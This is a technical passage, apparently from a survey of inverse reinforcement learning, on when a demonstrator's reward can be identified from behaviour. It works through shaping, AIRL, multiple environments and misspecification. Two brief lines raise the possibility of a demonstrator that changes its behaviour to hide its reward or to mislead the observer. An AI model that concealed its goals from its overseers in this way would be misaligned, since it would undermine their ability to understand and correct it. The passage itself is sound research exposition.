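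It remains to rule out any other solution. Let g(s) be the difference between the agent's soft value and v(s), divided by τ. Substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equation gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s′|s, a) g(s′)).

The right side is an average, so it cannot exceed exp(γ max g). In the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ max g, so max g ≤ 0. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g ≥ 0, so g is zero everywhere. The reward is unique because a soft-optimal policy satisfies τ ln π = Q − V, and once V is fixed, this equation determines each reward.

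Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the running example, the reward has four entries and the policy supplies two independent numbers, so the observer can choose v(L) and v(R) freely. One of the n free numbers is harmless, because raising v by the same amount in every state only adds a constant to the reward.

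The economists Magnac and Thesmar had already proved this for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). The ambiguity grows if the reward can change over time. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use a version of the theorem with a separate free function for each time step, so a problem with two states and 20 time steps leaves 40 numbers free. They conclude that recovering just any reward that produces the policy is "not particularly meaningful".

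### Why a perfect fit is not evidence

The theorem requires only that the policy give every action a nonzero probability. If the observer allows any reward and watches a single environment, each such policy has a reward that fits it perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the behavioural model is right.

For example, imagine an agent that wants to be in L, where its reward is ln 9, but wrongly believes that "stay" switches state and "move" does not. In L, it tries to remain and picks "move" three times in four, which takes it to R. In R, it tries to leave and picks "stay" three times in four, which keeps it there. Its occupancy measure is identical to that of the original demonstrator, which wanted R. An observer who assumes that the agent knows its controls can therefore fit its behavior perfectly while wrongly inferring that it prefers R.

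An agent's behavior can contradict the method's assumptions only if the observer restricts the rewards. If the reward in the two-state environment can depend only on the state, a soft-optimal agent must head for R with the same probability from both states. An agent that heads for R 75% of the time from L and 50% of the time from R would therefore contradict the assumptions, but the agent with backwards controls is still consistent with them.

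Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL is equivalent to behavioural cloning, for finite samples as well as unlimited data, if the observer considers only rewards of the form τ ln p(a|s), where p is a policy. Every full-support policy has a reward of this form, so leaving the reward unrestricted adds no testable prediction about the environment where the data were collected.

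Cao and colleagues demonstrated the problem numerically. They generated a random environment with 10 states and five actions, and gave an optimiser the exact transition probabilities and the exact soft-optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95. From six random starting points, the optimiser reduced the error in the policy to the order of one in ten thousand, but the rewards it found were still wrong. Sampling error could not have caused this, since the optimiser used no sampled data.

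More data would not have identified the demonstrator's reward either. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves finite-sample error bounds for recovering the reward that a least-squares rule selects from the set of compatible rewards, but the demonstrator may have a different one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that when the behavioural model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's.

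### Potential shaping

The free function has a history in ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, for instance by paying an agent for getting closer to its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer was potential shaping, which adds

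γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, called the potential.

Over a whole path, the bonuses nearly all cancel. The γΦ(s₁) from the first step offsets the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that going round a loop can earn a bonus, correcting a common misstatement that it can't. With a potential of −1 in every state and a discount factor of 1/2, every step earns a bonus of 1/2, even in a loop. But the discounted bonuses always add up to 1, so looping brings no advantage.

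Shaping leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged for the same reason. It lowers every soft action value in a state by Φ(s), which cancels when the agent compares actions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the shaping theorem for this case.

If two rewards fit the same soft-optimal policy and have soft value functions v₁ and v₂, the second is the first plus shaping with potential v₁ − v₂, averaged over the possible next states. For rewards that depend on states and actions, the ambiguity in Cao and colleagues' theorem is therefore exactly potential shaping. The 1999 theorem's claim that only shaping is safe concerns changes that must preserve optimal policies whatever the environment, and it also allows the reward to be multiplied by a positive number. In one known environment, many other changes leave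 an optimal agent's behaviour the same, such as lowering the reward of an action it never takes. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with some probability, so lowering that reward would change its behaviour.

### Relabelling the actions

The table shows three rewards that make the demonstrator in the running example exactly soft-optimal. The last column gives their predictions for a new environment where the actions' effects are swapped, so "stay" switches state and "move" does not.

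| Reward | L, stay | L, move | R, stay | R, move | Chance of going from L to R after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 3/4 |
| Log of the policy | −1.39 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −1.39 | 1/4 |
| Bounty for leaving L | 2.20 | 6.59 | 0 | −4.39 | 1/2,188 |

Under the true reward, the agent takes whichever action leads to R, so in L it switches to "stay" and reaches R as often as before.

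Using the log of the policy as the reward gives the opposite prediction. Its exponentials still sum to one in each state, so the agent still acts as if it were myopic and chooses each label with the same probability as before. In L it still picks "move" three times in four, but "move" now keeps it in L. Under the true reward, it would earn about 0.55 instead of 1.65.

The third reward has v(L) = 2 ln 36 and v(R) = 2 ln(4/3). In the original environment, it gives a large bonus for moving out of L and a penalty for moving out of R. After the swap, the agent can get the bonus without leaving L, so it almost never goes to R.

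For a general choice of v, the predicted log odds of going from L to R after the swap are v(R) − v(L) − ln 3. The original data do not constrain v(R) − v(L), so they are compatible with any probability of this move strictly between 0 and 1.

This is consistent with the 1999 theorem that shaping is safe in every environment, because the theorem doesn't cover the version of the reward in the table. In the original environment, choosing "move" in L and arriving in R always happen together, so an observer can also describe the log of the policy as a reward of ln(3/4) for any step that ends in R and ln(1/4) for any step that ends in L. This version differs from the true reward by shaping in the strict sense, since it depends on the actual next state, and it correctly predicts 3/4 after the swap. The version in the table fails because it attaches the same numbers to the actions' labels. An observer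 can't tell from the original data which version is right.

The three rewards in the table imply different goals for the agent, so this is the substantive kind of ambiguity that Amin and Singh would resolve by observing the agent in more environments.

### Which uses of a reward survive

An observer may not need to know the exact reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare how much ambiguity a data source leaves about the reward with how much is acceptable for a given use. The ambiguity is safe for that use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result.

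Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which adds another kind of ambiguity. The reward for an action affects a soft-optimal agent's choice only through its average over the possible next states. Raising the reward for one next state and lowering it for another therefore leaves the policy unchanged, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, and prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to redistribution and potential shaping. The same holds for the demonstrators in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method.

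The table applies these results to data from a soft-optimal demonstrator.

| Use of the inferred reward | Do all fitting rewards agree? |
|---|---|
| Predicting the demonstrator in the same environment | Yes |
| Finding an optimal policy for the same environment | Yes |
| Comparing two actions in the same state | Yes |
| Comparing two policies' expected rewards from the same start | Yes |
| Comparing the values of two states | No |
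| Comparing two individual paths | Only with the same start and certain outcomes |
| Predicting or planning in a changed environment | No |

The result in the second row is useful for training an apprentice. In the running example, the best plan under all three rewards is to move to R and stay there, so the observer can train an apprentice that avoids the demonstrator's lapses without knowing which reward is the true one. This assumes that the lapses really are mistakes; for the agent with backwards controls, the apprentice would go to exactly the wrong place.

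Shaping does not change how policies compare, because it shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount. The third reward in the example adds 2 ln 9, about 4.39, to all of them, so the demonstrator scores 6.04 instead of 1.65. But shaping changes each state's value by a different amount, so an observer's inference about whether the demonstrator would rather start in L or in R depends on the arbitrary choice of v.

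Redistribution makes changes of environment even riskier. If an agent can bet on a fair coin, a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing averages zero, as does a reward of 100 for winning and −100 for losing, so the two rewards predict the same betting. If the coin is then replaced by one that wins 60% of the time, the average is 0.2 under the first reward and 20 under the second. A reward of −100 for winning and 100 for losing also fits the original data, but its average with the new coin is −20.

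Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, there is, for any number, a reward that fits the original data and averages to that number in the new environment. They point out that engineers often learn a reward in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a slight difference can do this much damage only if the rewards are enormous. If all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, changing the coin's chance of winning from 50% to 51% changes the average payoff by at most 0.02. Limiting the reward therefore partly protects against small changes, but not against a swap of the controls.

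Another way to avoid redistribution is to assume that rewards do not depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues say that this also restricts the available shaping in most environments. That is true of shaping in the strict sense, because a bonus for the actual next state may no longer be an admissible reward. But replacing that bonus with its average over the possible next states, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, so all n numbers are still free even when transitions are random.

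### States the demonstrator never visits

The theorem assumes the observer knows the whole policy. An occupancy measure determines the policy only in the states the demonstrator visits, and in other states the reward can be almost anything.

A soft-optimal demonstrator tries every action, so it eventually visits every state it can reach from its starting point. Skalse and colleagues show that its paths do not constrain the reward for transitions it can never reach, and that they leave the reward elsewhere open to shaping and redistribution. If the two-state environment had a third room with no door, the demonstrator would behave the same whether the reward there was high or low. The observer would therefore have no basis for predicting what it would do if someone added a door.

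An optimal demonstrator also avoids some states that it could reach. Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent with such a demonstrator's paths if some way of filling in the missing part of the policy makes the whole policy optimal. Avoiding a state is then weak evidence about the state itself. Suppose an agent starts in R and never leaves. Staying in L might be worth a million per step, provided that the penalty for leaving R is more than a million. An observer who sees only that the agent remains in R cannot tell whether the reward in L is low or the penalty for leaving R is high.

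### Why an optimal demonstrator reveals less

An optimal demonstrator reveals less about its reward than one that makes mistakes, even in the states it visits. The optimal demonstrator's choices show which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others.

For an optimal demonstrator, a reward fits if there is a value function v such that

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ≤ v(s),

with equality for the actions that the demonstrator takes and strict inequality for all others. Skalse and colleagues assume here that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action, so an action it never takes must be worse. This excludes the zero reward.

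Each action that the demonstrator never takes therefore falls short of the best one by an unknown positive amount. If an agent in the two-state environment always heads for R, the observer can choose v(L), v(R) and the two positive shortfalls, which gives as many free numbers as the reward has entries. The behaviour rules out some rewards but fixes none of these four numbers. The soft-optimal demonstrator also leaves v(L) and v(R) free, but at temperature 1 its odds of three to one fix the shortfall for heading to L at exactly ln 3 in both states.

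The same thing happens when people compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons of path fragments leave the reward more ambiguous than comparisons with random errors, if those errors become exponentially rarer as the difference in reward grows. The frequency of errors then measures the size of the difference.

Between these extremes, the amount of data matters. If a demonstrator picks the worse of two actions once in 10,000 choices, the shortfall is about 9.2. An observer who records 1,000 choices in that state has a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. In that case, the observer could conclude only that the shortfall is probably more than about 5.8.

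The mistakes are informative only if the observer knows how they depend on the reward. Suppose an agent wants to be in R but takes the wrong action one time in four, regardless of how much reward it loses. It produces the same occupancy measure as the soft-optimal demonstrator, so the observer again infers a shortfall of ln 3, even though the true shortfall could be a thousand times larger.

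## Evidence that narrows the set of rewards (from 2022)

Observing a soft-optimal demonstrator in a single environment determines the reward only up to one free number for each state. If an observer can narrow the reward down to a single added constant, that reward predicts what the demonstrator would do under any other transition probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their own earlier proof that the reward must be known this precisely if the predictions have to be exact for every small change to even one environment. The extra information can come from an assumption about the reward or from observing the demonstrator in more than one situation.

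### Rewards that depend only on the state

The usual assumption is that the agent cares where it is and not what it does there. In the running example, suppose that being in R is worth x more than being in L, whichever action the agent takes. Both states offer the same two destinations, so their soft values also differ by exactly x. With a discount factor of 1/2, heading for R is worth x/2 more than heading for L, and at temperature 1 this difference is the log odds of heading for R. If p is the probability of heading for R, then

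r(R) − r(L) = 2 ln(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 3/4, this gives ln 9, the true reward. The factor of 2 is the temperature divided by the discount factor, so the observer has to know both. An observer who thought the discount factor was 0.9 would infer a gap of 1.22 instead of 2.20.

Under the general condition given by Cao and colleagues, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when every non-constant function of the state has, in at least one state, an expected next value that depends on the action. The condition fails for a worker who alternates between day and night shifts regardless of their actions. Adding c to every day reward and subtracting c/γ from every night reward does not change the worker's choices, because each day's bonus cancels the following night's penalty after discounting.

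The assumption can also be false. Suppose an agent values R at ln 81 (4.39) but incurs a penalty of ln 3 whenever it chooses "move" in L or "stay" in R, the two actions that lead to R. It heads for R three times in four from both states, as the original demonstrator did. The formula gives 2.20, half the true value of R, and the observer cannot detect the error from the data.

### Adversarial IRL

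Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the state-only assumption to large environments. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier against an apprentice, as GAIL does, but gives the classifier a particular form. The estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π is the apprentice's current policy. The apprentice trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a|s), or f plus an entropy bonus.

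If f can be any function of the state and action, it ends up equal to the log of the demonstrator's policy. This is the reward that made the opposite prediction when the two actions in the running example swapped effects. Fu and his co-authors therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h absorbs any potential shaping, leaving g as the reward. They proved that, in a deterministic environment with a state-only true reward, g is the true reward plus a constant and h is the value function plus a constant. In the running example, g(L) = 0, h(L) = 2 ln 4 and h(R) = 2 ln 12, so a step from L to R has f = ln 12 − 2 ln 4 = ln(3/4), the log of the probability that the demonstrator takes that step.

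The proof does not extend to environments with random transitions. In these environments, f depends on the next state but the log of the policy does not, so the two generally cannot be equal at every step. Fu and colleagues treat f in this case as a noisy estimate based on one sampled outcome.

The AIRL experiments tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and then training a new agent on it in another with significantly different dynamics. AIRL's state-only version produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored reward shaping failed. Without a change of environment, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the only reward was for acting in one particular state, it recovered the true reward. The demonstrators in all of these tests were agents trained on a known reward, so the tests do not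 show how often real demonstrators have state-only rewards.

Fu and colleagues also claim that a reward must be state-only to give the right behaviour under all dynamics. This can hold only if the true reward is state-only, since any true reward does so.

Cao and colleagues corrected another part of the theory, the condition that AIRL's guarantee places on the environment. The guarantee requires that all states be linked, where two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. On some readings, this condition ignores whether the agent has any influence over where it goes. If there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. They proved that linking is the right condition when transitions are deterministic, or when each state has as many independent actions as possible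 next states. Other environments must meet their more general condition. The small random environments very probably met it, since comparing the four actions gives 48 equations for 16 unknown values.

### Behaviour near a deadline

A known deadline can identify a reward even if the reward depends on actions. Cao and colleagues credit the result for deterministic environments to a 2021 paper by Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon, and extend it to random transitions.

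Suppose the demonstrator in the running example starts in L, makes two choices and then stops, with no reward for where it finishes. Only the immediate reward matters at the last choice, and there the demonstrator chooses evenly in both states, so the two actions must have equal rewards in each state. At the first choice it heads for R three times in four. Because the actions have equal rewards, it must prefer R because R is a better place to make the last choice. Half of R's advantage equals ln 3, so the observer can infer that the full advantage is ln 9 without assuming a state-only reward.

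The method requires that the reward stay the same over time and that the observer know the value of finishing in each state. The agent must also be able to reach every state at the same time step, so this method also fails with the day and night shifts. It needs more data than watching one long run does, because the policy changes at each step before the deadline and the observer has to estimate it for each step from separate runs.

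### A second environment

An observer can drop both assumptions by watching the same demonstrator under different transition probabilities. In the running example, the second environment is the one with relabelled actions, where "stay" switches state and "move" does not. The demonstrator still heads for R three times in four.

Each environment on its own allows a whole family of rewards, with free values v(L) and v(R) in the original and w(L) and w(R) after relabelling. The two families describe the same four rewards, so the observer can set them equal. Comparing the two actions within either state gives

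(v(R) − v(L)) + (w(R) − w(L)) = 4 ln 3.

Comparing the sum of the two rewards in each state shows that the two gaps are equal, so each is 2 ln 3. The rewards in both families are therefore exactly those equal to the true reward plus a constant.

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments generally suffice, provided they differ enough that no non-constant change to the reward counts as shaping in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a computable test. They build a matrix from the two sets of transition probabilities, with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state in each environment. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its 2n columns are linearly independent.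 In 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, so the reward was identifiable in each. In a gridworld with 100 cells, changing the chance of a random move from 40% to 20% was enough to make the reward identifiable.

Data from a second environment can also show that the observer's assumptions are wrong. In the running example, the two policies supply four numbers, but the reward has only three unknowns, ignoring the constant. A reward therefore fits only if the data meet one restriction, that the log odds of heading for R, summed over the two environments, are the same from L as from R. Suppose an agent heads for R 75% of the time from both states in the original environment, but after the relabelling it has learned the new controls only in L and still chooses at random in R. The sums are then ln 9 from L and ln 3 from R, so no reward fits. With n states and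 k actions there are n(k − 2) + 1 such restrictions, or 201 for the 100-cell gridworld with four actions.

The table shows three demonstrators that satisfy the restriction. In the original environment, each heads for R 75% of the time from either state.

| What the demonstrator wants | Heads for R after relabelling | Reward inferred from both environments |
|---|---|---|
| R, worth ln 9 | 75% | R is worth 2.20 more than L |
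| R, worth ln 81, with a cost for "move" in L and "stay" in R | 96% | R is worth 4.39 more, with the correct cost |
| L, but it believes that "stay" switches state and "move" does not | 25% | L and R are worth the same, and it likes "move" in L and "stay" in R |

The second environment corrects the state-only formula's mistake about the agent in the middle row. For the last agent, whose belief happens to be true after the relabelling, the observer finds one reward that fits both environments perfectly, but that reward is wrong. Checking whether a reward fits both environments can therefore show that the assumptions are false, but not that they are true.

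### Two discount factors

Cao and colleagues also show that two demonstrators with the same reward can suffice in one environment if one is more patient than the other. Rolland and colleagues found that this works in exactly the environments where a single demonstrator would reveal a state-only reward. With two demonstrators, the observer doesn't have to assume that the reward is state-only, but does have to know both demonstrators' discount factors.

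In the running example, a demonstrator with a discount factor of 1/4 heads for R 63% of the time, compared with 75% for the original demonstrator. The reward gap between R and L is the difference in their log odds divided by the difference in their discount factors, which is 0.55/0.25, or 2.20. If the observer wrongly assumes that the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.4, the inferred reward has a gap of 5.49 and a spurious cost of 1.65 for heading towards R, yet it fits both demonstrators perfectly.

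*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found the same problem in a toy environment. For every pair of discount factors the observer might assume, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced the policies of two experts. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With more experts, a reward could reproduce all the policies only if the observer assumed the true discount factors.

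### What no number of demonstrators reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes something the agent never influences, such as the weather, the reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of demonstrators or environments. The agent would receive a bonus for sunshine whatever it did, so the bonus does not affect its behavior.

Demonstrations can support useful predictions even when they do not reveal the full reward. For example, a bonus for sunshine would not change the behaviour of an agent that cannot control the weather. In their windy gridworld, a random wind pushed the agent around. Four demonstrators who had faced different wind patterns did not reveal the full reward, but every reward that fitted all four gave the right behaviour under any other wind pattern.

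Restricting the reward to a few known features can restore identifiability. In a 400-state model, a firm with randomly varying productivity chose how much to invest. Two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. If those are the right features, the observer can recover the weights exactly, without even an unknown constant, because no combination of the features is constant.

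### Nearly identical environments

The rank test assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where an observer with finite data could pass the test and still get the reward backwards.

There are two states, one of which gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect, so its choices fit any state-only reward. In the second they have a slight effect in one state, whose size is β. The rank condition holds for any positive β. But the reversed reward, which penalises the good state, fits the first demonstrator exactly and the second with an error proportional to β. An observer needs a great deal of data to notice such a small error. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses 4.81 in reward and entropy. (That figure corresponds to an environment where the good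 state is permanent and the agent decides when to enter it. The transition rule printed in the paper gives a loss of only about 1.1.)

They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how much the shaping changes differ between two environments. In the running example, setting aside the shared constant, the angle between the original and relabelled environments is 53 degrees. For discount factors of 0.5 and 0.4, the angle is less than five degrees, and an error of 0.1 in the difference in log odds changes the inferred reward gap by 1.

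Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if two environments are different enough by this measure, a reward that nearly fits both demonstrators produces nearly optimal behaviour under any transition probabilities. With one demonstrator, the guarantee covers only small changes to that demonstrator's environment. Both results assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.

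### Rewards that change over time

A deadline no longer helps if the reward can change at every time step. Shehab and colleagues suggest choosing the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period of constant reward for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour before starting another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

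In a gridworld with 25 cells, 50 time steps and five true changes, the algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy. When given demonstrations instead, it needed eight million trajectories to find all five. With one million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 about one. The algorithm allows for sampling error, so with less data it returns a simpler history than the true one.

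They also assume that the changing rewards are all combinations of a few features, which the observer does not know in advance. Minimising the number of features directly is hard, so they solve an approximate version that a standard optimiser can handle. They test the recovered rewards in gridworlds with added walls or sticky cells, and measure how well the resulting policies predict the behaviour of an agent with the true reward.

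| Policy | With added walls | With sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copy of the original policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| MaxEnt IRL with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The few-features reward did almost as well as the true one. The constant-reward method did worse than copying, but it could not represent the true reward, which changed. The true reward was also built from two features, so the test suited the few-features assumption. A demonstrator whose preferences change often or in complicated ways would violate both assumptions, and the method would still return an answer.

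### Choosing which environment to watch

If environments differ in how much they reveal about the reward, the observer should choose them carefully. Amin and Singh (2016) studied how to choose them when the demonstrator never errs. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the first guarantees, to their knowledge, on how many demonstrations an observer needs to learn a transferable reward when choosing among environments.

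Their algorithm measures how strongly a change in the reward would alter the soft-optimal policy in each environment. If a change would leave the policy the same, as shaping does, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. The observer first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the one that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

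Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available environments then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. If the observer instead keeps taking the environments in turn, their guarantee weakens as the number of environments grows. An environment outside the available set may add a further loss that no amount of data removes, because it can depend on parts of the reward that none of the others reveal.

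They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each observer had ten environments and 100 demonstrations. In one set, the ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the other set included both near-duplicates and very different environments. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
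|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first cycle phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier adaptive method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most in the uneven set, where taking turns wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The version without the first phase did best, although the proof does not cover it. With only one environment, IRL transferred worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, so the usual argument for inferring a reward held here only when the observer had seen several environments.

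In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that it has no preference among the places it can reach.

These results rely on strong assumptions about the demonstrator. It must be soft-optimal in every environment, at a temperature the observer knows, and its reward must be a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues show that if the demonstrator is not quite optimal, or the observer has the wrong temperature, the guarantee gains an error term proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality under the assumed model. The simulated demonstrators in their main experiments satisfied the assumptions exactly. The demonstrator must also keep the same reward in every environment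 and not change its behaviour to hide that reward.

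## Demonstrators who do not choose as the model assumes (from 2023)

People have habits, get tired, hold false beliefs and are often still finding out what they like. A soft-optimal agent has none of these problems. It errs at random, and less often when the error would lose more reward. When a demonstrator departs from that pattern, the observer still recovers a reward, often one that fits the data perfectly. How misleading the reward is depends on the kind of departure. None of these departures involves an intention to mislead the observer, which would be a harder problem.

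### Two readings of maximum entropy

The exponential formula in MaxEnt IRL can be a forecast or a description of how somebody decides.

Used as a forecast, the maximum-entropy formula gives the least committed prediction that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. Ziebart's worst-case guarantee supports this use whatever the demonstrator's reasons for acting. The formula can also be read as a description of how the demonstrator chooses, which assumes that the demonstrator has a reward, computes the soft value of each option and chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, read it this way, as the assumption that people are "noisily rational".

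Suppose a woman turns left out of her drive nine mornings in ten because she used to work in that direction. A reward for turning left predicts her turns well, but she gains nothing from turning left and would be glad to lose the habit. The observer can call the fitted number a preference only on the second reading, since on the first it is just a multiplier that reproduces an average. The forecasting guarantee also covers only the environment that produced the data, so using the reward to predict her turns after she moves house relies at least partly on the second reading too.

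*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) similarly distinguishes two aims of IRL. Whether the reward matches the demonstrator's intentions matters a great deal for understanding someone's preferences, but not much for imitation, provided that the reward helps the apprentice. Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behaviour will be entirely accurate, except perhaps in narrow domains, and they cite evidence that human demonstrations differ observably from data generated by the standard models. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that noisy rationality explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but they worry that human errors are systematic, so an error that somebody keeps repeating looks like something they want.

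### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for anything that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of an agent's rationality, irrationality and bias. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs concern deterministic policies, but the demonstrator in the running example, which heads for R three times out of four, illustrates the problem equally well.

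| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | R is worth 2.20 more than L | It wants R and sometimes slips |
| Soft-optimal for the reverse of its reward | R is worth 2.20 less than L | It wants L and works against itself |
| Considers only the immediate reward, with exponential odds | The log of the policy | It likes the actions themselves |
| Follows a fixed habit whatever the reward | Anything at all | Its behaviour is unrelated to what it wants |

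All four pairs produce the same behaviour. The last row is also enough to prove the paper's first theorem. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. As a result, whatever policy an apprentice adopts in trying to help, there is a reward it cannot rule out under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

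Amin and Singh hoped to resolve substantive ambiguity by watching the demonstrator in more environments. That works when the observer knows the planner, but it cannot separate the first two rows of the table, because in every possible environment an agent that minimises the negative of a reward behaves exactly like one that maximises the reward.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and argue that this does not help, in three steps:

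1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate the policy with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can build the degenerate pairs directly from the policy. One of them combines the fixed habit with a reward of zero. Another combines a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum.
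3. The pair that a sensible person would endorse is probably more complex, since it also has to record which of the agent's actions are mistakes.

Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

These steps are less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose, the sensible pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and call their results semi-formal. Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ greatly in probability. Under a prior that halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one. But whether the maximiser or the minimiser needs the extra bits depends on how the language defines its operations,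 which is not evidence about anybody's preferences.

### What the observer has to add

Nobody seriously believes that people minimise their own rewards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the observer has to rule this out by assumption. They call this a normative assumption, meaning one about the planner or the reward that observation cannot supply, and compare the problem to Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so, given the theorem, they must share some normative assumptions, which a programmer could try to give to an algorithm.

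The observer can also study the planner separately, in tasks where the reward is known. If an experimenter pays the demonstrator an amount that makes R worth ln 9 more than L, and the demonstrator heads for R three times in four, this fixes the temperature at 1 and rules out the minimiser. The observer can then use the same planner to interpret what the demonstrator does when it isn't being paid.

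This seems to me the best reply available to an observer, but it assumes that the demonstrator wants the money and decides in the same way when nobody is paying. The first assumption is normative, and the second is a guess about how far the experiment generalises.

The assumption needed to infer a reward is easy to accept for a minimiser but much harder to accept in ordinary cases. For example, a smoker may buy cigarettes every day and say every day that she wants to quit. She may want to smoke and be saying what people like to hear, or she may want to quit and lack the willpower. Her statements are also behaviour, so they help only if the observer already has a view about when to trust them over her purchases. Reasonable people disagree about cases like this, and the inferred reward is at least as contestable as the view it depends on.

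### Which errors in the model are harmless

Once an observer has settled on a planner, it will be wrong in some respects. Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes matter. Let f be the observer's behavioural model, let g be the way the demonstrator really turns its reward into a policy, and decide in advance which differences between rewards are unimportant. The model f is robust to g if three conditions hold:

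- With no misspecification, f identifies the reward up to unimportant differences.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f could also produce, so the data never look impossible to the observer.
- Whenever f with one reward and g with another produce the same policy, the two rewards differ only in unimportant ways.

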